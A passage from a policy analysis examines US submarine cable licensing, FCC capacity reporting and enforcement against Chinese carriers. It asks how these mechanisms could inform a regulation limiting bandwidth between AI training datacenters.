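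Two days' notice is reasonable when inspectors are looking for an unapproved Chinese router. It would work less well against an operator that secretly runs extra wavelengths, because the operator could switch them off before the inspectors arrive. An AI regulator would need unannounced visits, or logs that the operator cannot edit.

Each company had to give officials a list of its main equipment, including the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), with each item's manufacturer, model and software version. It must give 15 days' notice before any maintenance, repair or replacement that would change the "quantum, function, configuration, operation, or location" of that equipment. Officials then have 30 days to approve or reject the change. If they reject it, the company may not expand the equipment or enhance its capabilities until the two sides resolve the problem.

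"Quantum" means amount, so officials would probably hear about many of the changes that raise lit capacity. The wording leaves some doubt, since a company could argue that adding a new unit is not maintenance, repair or replacement. The two deadlines are also mismatched, because a company could give its 15 days' notice and begin work while officials still had 15 days left to object.

Google's agreement deals with capacity more directly. If the cable's technical experts notify its owners of a capacity upgrade, Google must tell the government within five days and discuss it on request. Meta only has to discuss an upgrade if officials have received notice of it. Neither company needs permission for the upgrade itself, although the equipment clause may let officials object to the new hardware.

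**People, partners and data.** Many of the other terms are meant to keep PLDC and foreign spies away from the cable:

- Each company must have a security officer who is a US citizen and can respond at any hour.
- Officials approve the people who may enter the US equipment rooms without an escort.
- PLDC may not operate equipment on the Google and Meta segments or increase its share of the cable.
- Each company must report security incidents within 48 hours, and must assess every year the risks to sensitive data, including after the data leaves the cable.

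One condition restricts uses of the fiber other than communication. Google needs approval from the Navy, and Meta from the Defense Department, for distributed acoustic sensing, which turns a fiber into a long vibration sensor. This is a useful precedent because an interconnect rule might also allow a cable but restrict one use of it.

If a company breaks its agreement, the government can go to court or ask the FCC to revoke the license, impose a fine or disable the segment. If officials later decide that the agreement's terms have become inadequate, the company must address their concerns to the government's satisfaction. A similar clause would let an AI regulator tighten a limit when new training methods need less bandwidth, but companies would hesitate to build an expensive link if officials could change the terms at will.

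Applicants can also make their commitments in a letter. Team Telecom did not object to another cable, whose owners included subsidiaries of Meta and Microsoft, as long as the FCC required the owners to keep the promises in an April 2021 letter of assurances.

### ARCOS-1 and the importance of the route

The ARCOS-1 case was simpler than Pacific Light. Team Telecom opposed a segment to Cuba, partly because of its Cuban state customer. With Pacific Light, the committee could reject the Hong Kong landing and still accept those in Taiwan and the Philippines. The ARCOS-1 owners asked only for the connection to Cuba, so there was no other new landing to approve.

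A slower link to Cuba would have had the same landing point and the same customer. Capacity makes little difference to this kind of risk, since even a slow cable can carry many private messages.

In its 2025 order, the FCC adopted a presumption that it should refuse any application to land a cable in a foreign adversary country. The federal list of those countries includes Cuba and China, including Hong Kong. An interconnect rule could use a similar list for links that cross a border. The list would be easy to apply, but it would have no effect on a link between two American datacenters.

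### Ten standards in place of a review

Until this year, the FCC referred all submarine cable applicants to Team Telecom, according to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Proposes to Accelerate the Buildout of Secure Submarine Cable Infrastructure* (2026). The June 2026 order creates a faster route for applicants that certify that they meet ten standards. The law firm Akin describes them in Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026). In shortened form, they are:

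1. The applicant already has a license, granted after November 27, 2020, with a mitigation agreement. It has no new foreign investor with 10% or more since its last review. (From 2028, a license from the previous five years will count, including one granted through this exemption.)
2. No company under a foreign adversary's control owns even a small share of the cable, or may affect its operation through financing, a partnership or a merger.
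3. No senior official is under a foreign adversary's control or works on the cable from an adversary country.
4. The applicant will forbid customers to make deals that let an adversary-controlled company install, own or manage SLTE on the cable.
5. It will report its IRUs and capacity leases within 60 days of starting service, and every year after that.
6. The cable will not connect, directly or through an undersea branch, with a cable that an adversary-controlled company owns or operates, or with one that lands in an adversary country.
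7. The applicant will follow enhanced standards for cybersecurity and physical security.
8. It will report certain security incidents within 72 hours.
9. It will tighten control over who can enter its sites and systems.
10. It will accept continuing monitoring and inspection by the FCC and Team Telecom.

An applicant that certifies all ten is presumptively exempt from referral. Team Telecom has 30 days after the filing to object. Some renewals are also exempt if Team Telecom reviewed an application from the same company in the previous three years.

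Several standards turn terms from earlier agreements into general rules. The ban on interconnection resembles the Hong Kong clauses in the Pacific Light agreements, but it covers every adversary country and also depends on who owns the other cable. As Akin summarizes it, the ban lacks the agreements' broad wording about equivalent arrangements. The table of contents of the FCC's June draft lists an annual report and a third-party audit for exempt applicants, much like those Google and Meta accepted.

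The exemption favors companies that Team Telecom already knows. Google and Meta might qualify based on their 2021 agreements, but an AI developer building its first cable could not, however good its security, because it has no earlier license. The exemption is defensible if the aim is to reward a clean record, but it gives the largest operators an advantage over newcomers.

Companies probably cannot use the exemption yet. The FCC (2026) delayed the changes to section 1.40001, which deals with referrals to Team Telecom, in the final rule it published in July, and gave no date for them.

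The FCC presents the exemption as a way to speed up AI infrastructure. None of the ten standards concerns bandwidth, so the government might approve a very fast link between AI datacenters in Oregon and Japan without a full security review. An interconnect rule could still use the same procedure, letting small links go ahead on the operator's certification and requiring full reviews for large ones.

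### Which conditions would carry over

A Team Telecom review and an interconnect rule have very different aims. Suppose an American company with a clean record wants to connect AI datacenters in Oregon and Japan with 24 fiber pairs, each carrying 32 Tbit/s, for a total of 768 Tbit/s. Another company wants to carry email and phone calls to Japan on a single 8 Tbit/s pair, and a Chinese state firm owns a tenth of the project. Team Telecom would worry most about the second cable because of its Chinese investor, while an interconnect rule would target the first because it has almost a hundred times the capacity.

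An AI regulator would need to know how many chips are at each end of a link, how much bandwidth connects them, and whether they work on the same job. The Pacific Light agreements provide some of this information. Google and Meta must give officials a network map that covers the land route from the landing station to other facilities, along with the locations and functions of relevant datacenters, but they do not have to report how many chips those datacenters contain.

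| Condition | Risk in a cable review | Use in an interconnect rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to cut traffic within 24 hours | Hostile use of the cable | Yes, if officials can also order a partial cut and check it |
| No connection to certain places | Interception abroad | Yes, with named datacenters instead of Hong Kong |
| Visits and outside audits | Breach of the agreement | Yes, with less warning |
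| Equipment lists and notice of changes | Untrusted hardware | Yes, with the lit capacity added |
| Reports of IRUs and leases | Hostile customers | Yes, to learn who lights the fiber |
| Staff screening | Spies and sabotage | Only to protect the monitoring equipment |
| Limits on foreign owners | Foreign control | Little, since a domestic owner can also exceed a limit |
| Yearly data-risk assessments | Theft of personal data | No |

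Even the useful conditions would need stronger checks under an interconnect rule. In a cable review, the license holder usually wants what the government wants. Google has little reason to protect a spy in Hong Kong, so officials can let it control the switch that cuts the traffic. Under an interconnect rule, the license holder is the party most likely to break the limit, and cutting the traffic would interrupt its own training run, so officials would need their own way to confirm that the capacity had fallen.

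Neither the two Pacific Light agreements nor the ten standards limit capacity. Two agreements are a small sample, and Team Telecom may have limited capacity on some other cable. That would be unusual, because the government generally wants more capacity. When the Justice Department announced the 2021 agreements, its national security chief welcomed Google and Meta's ability to use "critical, additional cable capacity".

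Team Telecom would also struggle to justify a limit under its current mandate. The executive order mainly concerns foreign participation in American telecommunications, and any condition must address a risk to national security or law enforcement. The committee might be able to show such a risk for a link to a datacenter abroad. For a wholly American-owned cable between California and Hawaii, the President would probably have to broaden the order first, and the FCC would still need to justify the limit under the 1921 Act.

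## What must cable owners and carriers report?

Companies that hold cable landing licenses, and common carriers with capacity on a submarine cable, must report that capacity to the FCC every year. License holders also had to file precise maps of their cables by September 2026, and those with ties to a foreign adversary must soon start filing annual reports about themselves. An AI regulator could learn from these filings who holds capacity and how much of it is ready for use, but not which datacenters a cable connects, how much data passes between them, or what the data is for. A European rule on datacenter energy use comes closer to providing this information, because it makes larger datacenters report their bandwidth and traffic.

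### The capacity report, column by column

The annual capacity report is due by March 31 and gives a company's holdings as of the previous December 31. The FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) requires six capacity figures for every cable between the United States and a foreign point on which the company holds capacity. The figures are in gigabits per second, to one decimal place.

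Suppose a license holder owns 32 Tbit/s on one cable. It has granted another company an IRU for 8 Tbit/s, and it leases 2 Tbit/s from a co-owner. Of the 26 Tbit/s it now holds, 10 are ready for use. Its entries would be:

| Column | What it covers | Entry (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Cable ownership | Capacity the company owns | 32,000.0 |
| (b) Net IRUs | IRUs acquired, minus IRUs granted | −8,000.0 |
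| (c) Net inter-carrier leases | Bare capacity leased from others, minus capacity leased to others | 2,000.0 |
| (d) Net capacity held | The sum of (a), (b) and (c) | 26,000.0 |
| (e) Activated (lit) | Capacity in use or available for immediate use | 10,000.0 |
| (f) Non-activated (unlit) | Unused capacity that is not available for immediate use | 16,000.0 |

Column (b) shows only the net of IRUs acquired and granted, so a company that acquires an IRU for 8 Tbit/s and grants one for 8 Tbit/s on the same cable enters zero. The FCC can see that the first company in the example has parted with 8 Tbit/s, but these columns don't name the buyer. The buyer files its own report only if it is a licensee or a common carrier, and an AI developer that buys an IRU for private use may be neither.

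Activated capacity includes whatever a company sells to customers, uses itself, keeps in reserve for repairs, or leaves idle but ready. Column (e) is therefore a fair measure of lit capacity but a poor measure of traffic. It also combines a company's own use with its customers' use, so officials can't use it to tell whether a cable carries phone calls or a training run.

An officer of the company must certify that the figures are accurate and complete. If the company cannot give actual counts, it may estimate them, if possible by statistical sampling with a margin of error of at most 1%. The company must keep supporting records for three years, and the FCC may audit them. A late report can lead to a fine, and a false report can lead to criminal prosecution.

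A company can ask to keep its figures confidential by ticking a box and certifying that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position. It has to justify the request only if someone asks to see the data.

### What the public can see

Most companies tick the box. The FCC's *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables* lists 64 cables but gives the available capacity of only seven. For the other 57, readers get the name, the operator and the landing points. The FCC includes the confidential figures in its regional totals, given here in terabits per second for the end of 2022:

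| Region | Available capacity | Net capacity held by companies that filed | Activated | Activated share of net capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 3,296.1 | 3,027.2 | 159.6 | 5.3% |
| Atlantic | 1,270.8 | 1,015.4 | 338.2 | 33.3% |
| Pacific | 707.6 | 633.7 | 283.5 | 44.7% |
| Total | 5,274.4 | 4,676.3 | 781.3 | 16.7% |

The original total is 5,274,420 Gbit/s. The FCC was still quoting this figure, rounded to 5.3 million, when it announced its new cable rules in August 2025. Operators expected to reach 6,803 Tbit/s by the end of 2024. Analysys Mason's *Total US submarine cable capacity was 7107Tbit/s in 2023* (2025), from a consultancy with its own database, gives a higher figure of the same order of magnitude. The FCC released newer data, for the end of 2024, on December 17, 2025, almost a year later.

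These totals are small beside the largest AI networks. Meta's figure of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions is three to nine times the combined available capacity of all US-international cables in 2022, if Meta and the FCC count capacity the same way. WhiteFiber's 52-mile link, at 111.2 terabits per second, equals about a seventh of those cables' activated capacity. A regulator who monitored only submarine cables would miss most of the bandwidth between AI datacenters.

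The available capacity figures need careful reading because the FCC changed how companies count that capacity. In 2015, according to the FCC, companies had activated over 87% of capacity on these cables. By 2022 the share had fallen to 16.7%, because available capacity had grown 44-fold while activated capacity had grown from roughly 100 Tbit/s to 781 Tbit/s.

In December 2018, a revised manual clarified that available capacity was "also known as design capacity" and included both lit and unlit capacity. The reported figure for Taino-Carib, a cable to the British Virgin Islands, rose from 120 Gbit/s at the end of 2017 to 40,400 Gbit/s a year later. In 2019, the reported total for the Americas more than quadrupled, while the number of cables in service rose from 24 to 25. Companies upgraded cables in those years, but much of the increase probably came from the new way of counting. If a rule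 limited interconnect capacity, a company near the limit would choose whichever reading of "capacity" gave the lower number.

The totals also give a rough idea of how much capacity passes to companies that don't file. If every buyer and seller filed, the IRUs and leases would sum to zero. In the FCC's 2022 tables, they sum to minus 437 Tbit/s, so the companies that filed granted or leased out that much more than they obtained, presumably to customers outside the reporting system. The difference is 8.5% of the capacity they owned, and about 20% in the Atlantic region. Mistakes in the returns could account for some of it, and many of the buyers may be foreign carriers with no connection to AI. But an AI developer with a private IRU would also be among the buyers that don't file.

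### What changed in 2025

Each cable's owners also used to file a joint cable operator's report on its total available and planned capacity. The FCC dropped this report in its 2025 order, after Microsoft and an industry association complained that it forced joint owners to share sensitive figures with each other and that the capacity holders' reports already provided the same information.

The two sets of reports nearly agreed in 2022, when the holders' reports accounted for 96.9% of the capacity in the operators' reports. But in 2024 the FCC noted that discrepancies made the holders' figures an unreliable substitute for the operators'. It now expects clearer definitions to solve the problem. They may, but the FCC has given up an independent check that would have shown whether they did.

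Under the new definitions, companies must report three kinds of capacity:

- Available capacity is all the capacity, lit and unlit, based on the equipment now used on the cable.
- Planned capacity is what the company intends to have two years after the reporting date, including upgrades.
- Design capacity is the theoretical maximum, whatever equipment is in use or planned.

Suppose a fiber pair carries 10 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s each, on a type of equipment that could run 40. Its activated capacity would be 8 Tbit/s and its available capacity 32 Tbit/s. If the company intends to add 10 wavelengths within two years, planned capacity would presumably also be 32 Tbit/s, since it includes unlit capacity too. Design capacity might be 40 Tbit/s if better equipment could carry more. For an interconnect rule, the gap between activated and available capacity matters most, because the company could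 raise the link's speed by that much without laying fiber.

The FCC also extended the report to domestic submarine cables, such as those to Hawaii. Trade groups said these posed little security risk. The FCC replied that it could not see who held capacity on them, and cited one whose license holder's investors included the Chinese government or an organization based in China.

Two other additions would help more with datacenter links. For each fiber pair or band of wavelengths it sells, leases or buys, a company must name the cable, the landing points at both ends, and the company that manages the pair if the owner does not. The reporting company must also state whether it owns or controls submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) at either end of the cable.

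Team Telecom had asked the FCC to make license holders report on other companies that run SLTE on their cables, but the FCC's new question covers only the license holder's or carrier's own equipment. The question about fiber pairs partly makes up for this, since an IRU buyer that manages a pair should appear by name in the seller's report. But companies don't have to report each pair's capacity separately, so officials could learn that an AI developer manages one pair to Spain without knowing whether it has lit 10 wavelengths or 40.

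The 2025 order also lets the FCC share confidential capacity data with Team Telecom, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department without first giving companies a chance to object. No company had objected to such sharing since the FCC began announcing it in 2019.

None of the new answers is public yet. For the reports due in March 2026, the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026) dropped the operator's report but said the additions were not yet in force. The additions took effect on July 8, so they should first apply to the reports due by March 31, 2027.

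Even the expanded report would cost companies little. The FCC's *Supporting Statement* (2026) estimates that 133 companies will file: the 102 in the latest data, 21 license holders on domestic cables, and 10 more common carriers. Each would spend 20 hours on the report and one on a registration form, for 2,793 hours in all. At $31.98 an hour, that is $89,320, plus $12,000 for outside lawyers, or about $760 per company. FCC staff would spend another 399 hours, worth about $36,700, reviewing the reports.

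The estimate uses an hourly rate for paralegals and legal assistants. The real cost is likely higher, because a company would probably need an engineer to count its wavelengths. But even ten times the estimate would be only about $1 million a year across the whole industry, so cost is a weak objection to asking AI companies for similar figures.

### Maps, foreign ties and outages

Anyone who held a license before July 8, 2026, had until September 8 to give the FCC a route position list, a table of coordinates that traces the cable from end to end. In *The Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions* (2026), the FCC requires the latitude and longitude of each position, the distance between positions, and the total length. Companies also include the water depth and burial depth where they have those figures. If a cable has several license holders, one files for all of them.

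The list must include the foreign and land sections of the cable, the landing stations, and other places where SLTE is located or from which staff operate it. The SLTE locations may be the most useful detail for an AI regulator, since some SLTE is now in datacenters. But the owners prepare the list, and it's unclear whether they must include every building where a customer has installed equipment. A company could ask for a waiver only if it showed that the information was unavailable by the deadline. The FCC withholds the exact locations near the shore and on land from the public because they would also help a saboteur.

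The foreign-adversary annual report is for license holders that the FCC considers a higher risk. A company must file if any of these applies:

- a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct it;
- it is on the Covered List;
- it, or a company it is affiliated with, has lost or been refused an FCC approval on national-security or law-enforcement grounds;
- its license covers a cable that lands or operates in a foreign adversary country.

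Such a company must update most of the information that a new applicant supplies, including its ownership, the cable's details and its outside service providers. The first reports are due within six months of the rule's effective date, by early January 2027, unless the FCC changes the deadline. In 2024, the FCC identified eight cable systems whose license holders probably qualify, among them FASTER and JUPITER in the Pacific. A second FCC *Supporting Statement* (2026), on the licensing rules, estimates 25 reports a year, each taking 24 hours. Each report also carries a $1,445 fee.

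The FCC first proposed that all license holders update their information every three years. Cable companies objected to the burden, and the FCC limited the duty to the riskier group. Everyone else mainly has to keep basic details, such as contacts, up to date. The FCC said in 2025 that it doesn't ordinarily receive new information on a cable's ownership during the 25-year license unless a sale, a renewal or a new foreign affiliation prompts a filing. An AI regulator could hardly accept such infrequent updates, because an operator can quickly multiply a fiber's capacity.

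Separate FCC rules require license holders to report an outage when a section of cable between two sets of SLTE loses its connection for at least 30 minutes, or when any fiber pair fails for at least four hours, even if the traffic moves to another cable. The reports help officials follow damage and repairs. A datacenter link running without faults at four times its permitted capacity would not trigger a report.

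### The FCC's missing list of SLTE operators

In its 2025 order, the FCC said it had "incomplete information as to the identities and the number of SLTE owners and operators". It was also unsure of its license holders. Some licensed cables may never have entered service, and some companies on record may be insolvent or out of business.

The one-time information collection is meant to fill both gaps. Each license holder would name the companies that run SLTE on its cable and the cable's other license holders, and would describe the landing stations and equipment. It would also disclose any Covered List equipment, any service provider under a foreign adversary's control, and any provider that can access the cable's systems from an adversary country.

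A license holder that still lacks some answers after reasonable checks may certify that its return is accurate to the best of its knowledge and explain what is missing. This is fair to the company but leaves a gap in the list. For example, a cable owner may not know who runs the equipment on a fiber pair that its customer has partly resold.

When the FCC published the order in October 2025, it delayed the collection indefinitely. By April 2026 it still had no cost estimate, and it said in its statement on the licensing rules that it would complete the collection in the future. INCOMPAS was still asking for the collection in late August, two months after the FCC adopted the licensing rule that the answers were meant to inform. An AI regulator would do better to count the operators of datacenter links before writing a rule, if only to learn whether it would apply to 20 companies or 2,000.

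### Bandwidth reports from European datacenters

EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires operators of datacenters with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report to a European database by May 15 each year. The first round of reporting was in September 2024. The EU wrote the regulation to track energy efficiency, so most of the figures concern electricity, cooling, water and waste heat. But its second annex also requires operators to report the bandwidth into and out of the site and the amount of data that passes in each direction over the year.

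This is the closest existing duty to the one an interconnect rule needs. It applies to the datacenter, regardless of who owns the fiber or whether the operator is a telecom company, and it covers both traffic and capacity. Together, the two figures can be used to estimate average use. A 10 Tbit/s connection running at full speed all year would carry about 39 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) in each direction. If the operator reported 10 exabytes, average use would be about a quarter of capacity.

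Operators must also report the installed IT power, from which a regulator could estimate the number of chips. At Epoch AI's ratio of 10 gigawatts to 3.7 million GPUs, the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold corresponds to about 185 GPUs. That is low enough to cover any site that matters for large-scale training, though someone could stay below it by spreading chips over many small rooms.

The main weakness is that operators report bandwidth and traffic as totals for the site. They don't have to break them down by connection or name the datacenter at the other end. A site with one 8 Tbit/s link to another AI datacenter would look the same as one with 8 Tbit/s of connections to millions of internet users. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt, and the public sees only aggregate data.

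### Following one link through the filings

Suppose an American AI developer connects a datacenter in inland Virginia with another in Spain. It has an IRU in a dark fiber pair on someone else's submarine cable, runs its own SLTE in both buildings, and has lit 10 of a possible 40 wavelengths, each carrying 800 Gbit/s. No company involved has ties to a foreign adversary. The developer has no license and is not a common carrier, so it currently files nothing with the FCC about this link, and officials would have to rely on the other filings.

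| Filing | What officials would learn | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Cable owner's capacity report, on the new form | The developer manages a pair that lands in Virginia and Spain | The lit capacity of that pair |
| Developer's own capacity report, once SLTE owners need licenses | 8 Tbit/s activated, 32 Tbit/s available, SLTE at both ends | The two datacenters, the traffic and its purpose |
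| Route position list | The cable's path, and perhaps the buildings with the developer's SLTE | Who uses which pair, and at what speed |
| Foreign-adversary annual report | Nothing, because no one has to file | Everything about the link |
| Outage report | That the pair failed, if it ever does | Capacity and traffic in normal use |
| One-time SLTE collection, once it takes place | The developer's name, if the cable owner knows it | Any change after the filing date |
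| EU datacenter report | Bandwidth, yearly traffic and IT power of the Spanish site | That the other end is in Virginia |

If officials could combine all the filings, they could make a good guess at the link. They would know that the developer controls a fiber pair between the two countries, that 8 Tbit/s of the pair's capacity is lit, and that the developer's Spanish datacenter has at least that much bandwidth. But different authorities hold the filings, and most of the useful figures are confidential. If both datacenters were in the United States and the fiber ran over land, none of these filings would be required.

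The developer's purpose would still be a guess in any case. The developer might use the 8 Tbit/s to train a model across both sites, or to copy stored data from one to the other. Regular bursts of traffic many times an hour would suggest training, but a yearly total doesn't show them.

Annual filing also leaves time to hide a change. If the developer lit the remaining 30 wavelengths on January 2, 2027, the increase would first appear in a capacity report due on March 31, 2028, almost 15 months later. If the developer switched them off before December 31, 2027, it would never have to report them as activated.

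## How well have these controls been enforced?

US regulators have revoked the authorizations of four Chinese state-owned carriers since 2021, and the carriers lost every appeal. But officials took many years to act, and one of the four still connects American internet providers to China. Courts would probably support an AI regulator that had good evidence of a breach. The telecom agencies have found it harder to detect breaches than to win in court, and harder still to end the activity afterwards.

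The best-documented cases involve telephone and data carriers rather than submarine cables. Section 214 of the Communications Act requires these common carriers to have FCC authorization for their lines. Since the FCC and Team Telecom supervise both carriers and cables, the cases are reasonable evidence of how they would enforce a condition on a cable.

### What the Senate found in 2020

In June 2020, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to U.S. Networks*, a staff report on three of these carriers: China Telecom Americas, China Unicom Americas and ComNet. The report drew on documents and on interviews with officials and company representatives. All three had operated in the United States since the early 2000s. Team Telecom had obtained security commitments from China Telecom and ComNet but not from China Unicom, and it had visited China Telecom only twice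 in more than ten years.

At the time, Team Telecom was an informal working group with no legal authority of its own and no deadlines. Its early agreements also gave it few ways to check whether companies were keeping their promises.

Executive Order 13913, which the President had signed two months before the report came out, was meant to fix much of this. It made the committee official, set time limits, and let members review licenses that the FCC had already granted. The FCC then revoked the authorizations of China Telecom in 2021, and of China Unicom, Pacific Networks and ComNet in 2022. Enforcement seems to have improved, though not only because of the order. Executive-branch agencies recommended revoking China Telecom's authorization only five days after the President signed the order, so they must have done most of the work under the old system.

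### The case against China Telecom

China Telecom's authorizations have file numbers from June 2001 and July 2002, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026). In 2007, the company made security promises to the executive branch in a letter of assurances. The FCC treated compliance with that letter as an express condition of the company's international authorizations.

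The government had two kinds of complaint, the first about what the company might do. The FCC found that the Chinese government could influence or direct the company, and that the company's position in American networks gave it opportunities to monitor, store, disrupt or misroute communications. The FCC considered further security commitments but decided they would not be enough.

Second, the FCC found that China Telecom had broken its 2007 promises. In one breach, the company failed to tell the executive branch that it had applied to the FCC for signaling codes, which identify a company's equipment to foreign telephone networks. The FCC also noted that the company's network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, including some US government traffic, often for several months at a time.

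The FCC handled the China Telecom case in writing. In 2020, it ordered the company to show why it should keep its authorizations, and later that year it opened formal proceedings. According to Judge Edwards's opinion for the appeals court (Edwards, 2023), there were two rounds of written submissions and one round of public comments before the FCC decided. The agency released the revocation order on November 2, 2021.

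China Telecom then argued in court that the order was arbitrary and lacked substantial evidence. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the challenge in December 2022. The government had also submitted classified evidence from foreign-intelligence surveillance, but according to Justia's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. FCC* (2023), the FCC maintained throughout that the unclassified record alone justified its decision.

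Given this decision, an AI regulator might be able to act on documents and network records without revealing its intelligence sources. The decision would be less useful in a submarine cable case, because the court was not interpreting the Cable Landing License Act or its hearing requirement.

Enforcement was slow, however. The FCC revoked the authorizations almost 19 months after the agencies' April 2020 recommendation, and the court case lasted another 13 months. A large AI training run typically takes a few months, so a developer that exceeded a bandwidth limit to train a model would finish long before a regulator working at that pace revoked its license. An interconnect rule would need to let the regulator order an immediate reduction in capacity while the case continued, similar to the 24-hour interruption clause in the Pacific Light agreements.

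### What the company could still do afterwards

The FCC's order gave China Telecom 60 days to stop the services it provided under section 214, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Terminates China Telecom Services in the US*. The order did not require the company to leave the country, remove its equipment or end its relationships with other networks.

Section 214 generally applies to common-carrier telecommunications, and the FCC does not currently read it as covering internet-based services. China Telecom could therefore keep running datacenters and points of presence (PoPs), the sites where a network connects to others. In May 2026, TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech* reported that the company's website listed eight PoPs in the United States. China Mobile also listed PoPs in several American cities, although the FCC refused to authorize its American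 subsidiary in 2019.

These sites are still in use. China Telecom connects more than 30 American internet providers to China and nearby countries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026). The company says it is not a security threat, and the connections appear to be legal.

The revocations left a second gap. In 1999, the FCC gave all domestic carriers blanket authority to build and run lines within the United States. It revoked that authority for the four named companies but not for their affiliates and subsidiaries, so a sister company could offer the same domestic service without filing an application. The FCC now acknowledges that the blanket system gives it no opportunity to judge these companies.

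Under a blanket license for datacenter links, if a regulator banned one company for exceeding a limit, its parent could move the link to another subsidiary, which would already have permission. To prevent this, the rule would have to exclude the whole corporate group from the start.

The FCC tried to close the first gap in 2024 by extending the revocations to internet service as part of its net neutrality rules. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, blocked those rules in 2025, according to the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026).

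### Cutting off the network sites

In October 2025, the FCC took action against HKT, a Hong Kong carrier affiliated with China Unicom. On April 30, 2026, it proposed to remove blanket domestic authority from every company on the Covered List, along with their current and future affiliates and subsidiaries. An excluded company could still apply individually, and the FCC would ask Team Telecom for advice.

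In the same document, the FCC asked whether it should forbid American carriers to connect with these companies, including at any PoP or datacenter that they own or operate. It might allow exceptions for particular PoPs. The legal argument is that connecting with a company that has lost its authorization for security reasons is an "unreasonable practice", which the Communications Act forbids. Carriers normally have a duty to connect with each other, but the FCC would read the law as not extending that duty to companies without authorization.

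The FCC already does something similar with illegal robocalls. When it removes a voice provider from its robocall database, other providers must stop accepting that provider's traffic. The agency does not have to enter the provider's building or prove what its equipment is doing.

Enforcement through business partners could work for some datacenter links. A regulator could forbid fiber companies from leasing strands to an operator that had broken a limit. This would do little against a developer that owns the fiber and both buildings, since no other carrier would be involved. That case is realistic, because Microsoft built some of the fiber for its own AI network.

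American trade groups supported removing the companies' domestic authority but mostly opposed a broad ban on connections. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, warned that a ban on indirect connections could make it impossible to deliver traffic to parts of the world. INCOMPAS argued that people would still want to communicate with China and that their traffic would still reach these companies at some point. USTelecom, the main broadband association, wanted the FCC to define "interconnection" first. China Telecom, which has an interest in the outcome, predicted longer delays and higher cable costs for American carriers.

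The objection about indirect connections is strong for the public internet, where traffic crosses many networks and a carrier may not know its whole route, but weaker for a private link between two datacenters, whose ends are known. Rural and cable operators said that if the FCC extended the ban to any company under a foreign adversary's control, carriers would have to investigate ownership information that isn't public. That problem would apply to private links as well as the public internet. An interconnect rule would be easier to follow if the regulator published a list of the operators that others may not serve.

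By late 2026, the FCC had not adopted the ban on connections. It voted on November 19 to block China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers, according to *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026). Three weeks before the vote, *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access*, in The Straits Times, described bans on connecting to US networks and running datacenters as still under consideration. *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, described them the same way after the vote. Five years after the revocation, the FCC was still deciding whether China Telecom could keep its network sites.

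### The dispute over delay

Before 2020, Team Telecom had no deadline for its reviews. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied for an authorization in 2011, and the FCC refused it in 2019. Cases since the 2020 executive order have moved faster, but have often exceeded the 210 days allowed for the two stages of review. The American owners of the Pacific Light cable waited 461 days from the FCC's referral until NTIA filed their signed agreements. Meta's application for the Anjana cable was still pending after about 32 months. These are only three cases, and they were probably harder than average.

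Cable companies argue that slow reviews and individually negotiated terms deter investment, because owners have to commit money to a cable before they know what conditions they will face. The Pacific Light owners had laid most of their cable when Team Telecom opposed the Hong Kong landing. But the delay also came from a disagreement about the route and the investors, and Team Telecom would probably have opposed the landing even if the review had been faster.

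It is hard to tell from capacity figures whether reviews have held back investment. Activated capacity on US-international cables grew almost eightfold between 2015 and 2022, while the reviews continued. Much of this growth could have come from new equipment on existing cables, which doesn't normally need a new license. The figures also don't show how many cables companies would have built under a faster system.

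The government has accepted part of the industry's argument. The ten security standards in the 2026 cable rules replace some of the negotiation with terms published in advance, but officials learn less about each applicant. FDD wants exempt applicants with reportable foreign ownership to answer Team Telecom's standard questions anyway, because the answers cover details that the standards do not. This seems a reasonable compromise if the applicant doesn't have to wait for a reply.

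The 1999 blanket authority went further in answering the same complaint. To encourage competition, the FCC let carriers start without applying and planned to withdraw permission from any that behaved badly. This eliminated the delay, but a quarter-century later the agency was still working out how to remove companies it considered dangerous.

Delay would matter more for AI datacenters than for most cables. A wait of 32 months is short compared with a cable's 25-year license, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. A developer that waited as long as Meta did for Anjana would lose much of the chips' value.

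### How officials learn of a breach

The telecom cases depended on evidence that an AI regulator may not have. For example, outsiders can often see misrouted internet traffic because networks announce to each other which routes they offer, but operators of private links between datacenters make no such announcements about those links.

| Conduct | Where evidence can be found | Would this work for extra capacity on a datacenter link? |
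|---|---|---|
| China Telecom misrouted traffic | Route announcements that other networks can see | No, because the link is private |
| It did not tell the executive branch about its applications for signaling codes | The FCC's own files | Only if the operator applied to some agency for the upgrade |
| Carriers without authorizations kept network sites | Their own websites | Perhaps, if the operator advertises its network |
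| A license holder ignores a request for information | The missing reply | Yes, for a missing report but not a false one |

The signaling codes show how poorly agencies can share information. The company had sent its applications to the FCC, so the FCC held evidence that the company had broken a promise to another part of the government. An AI regulator should be able to compare an operator's reports with filings at other agencies, such as permits for new power connections.

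Some carriers are likely to self-report more often. The law firm Wiley's *Unpacking The FCC’s International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026) describes an FCC order of October 29 that will make holders of international section 214 authorizations report any material change within 30 days, including changes to facilities, services and outside providers. Existing holders must also file a one-time description of their ownership and cross-border facilities, and may lose their authorizations if they break the rules.

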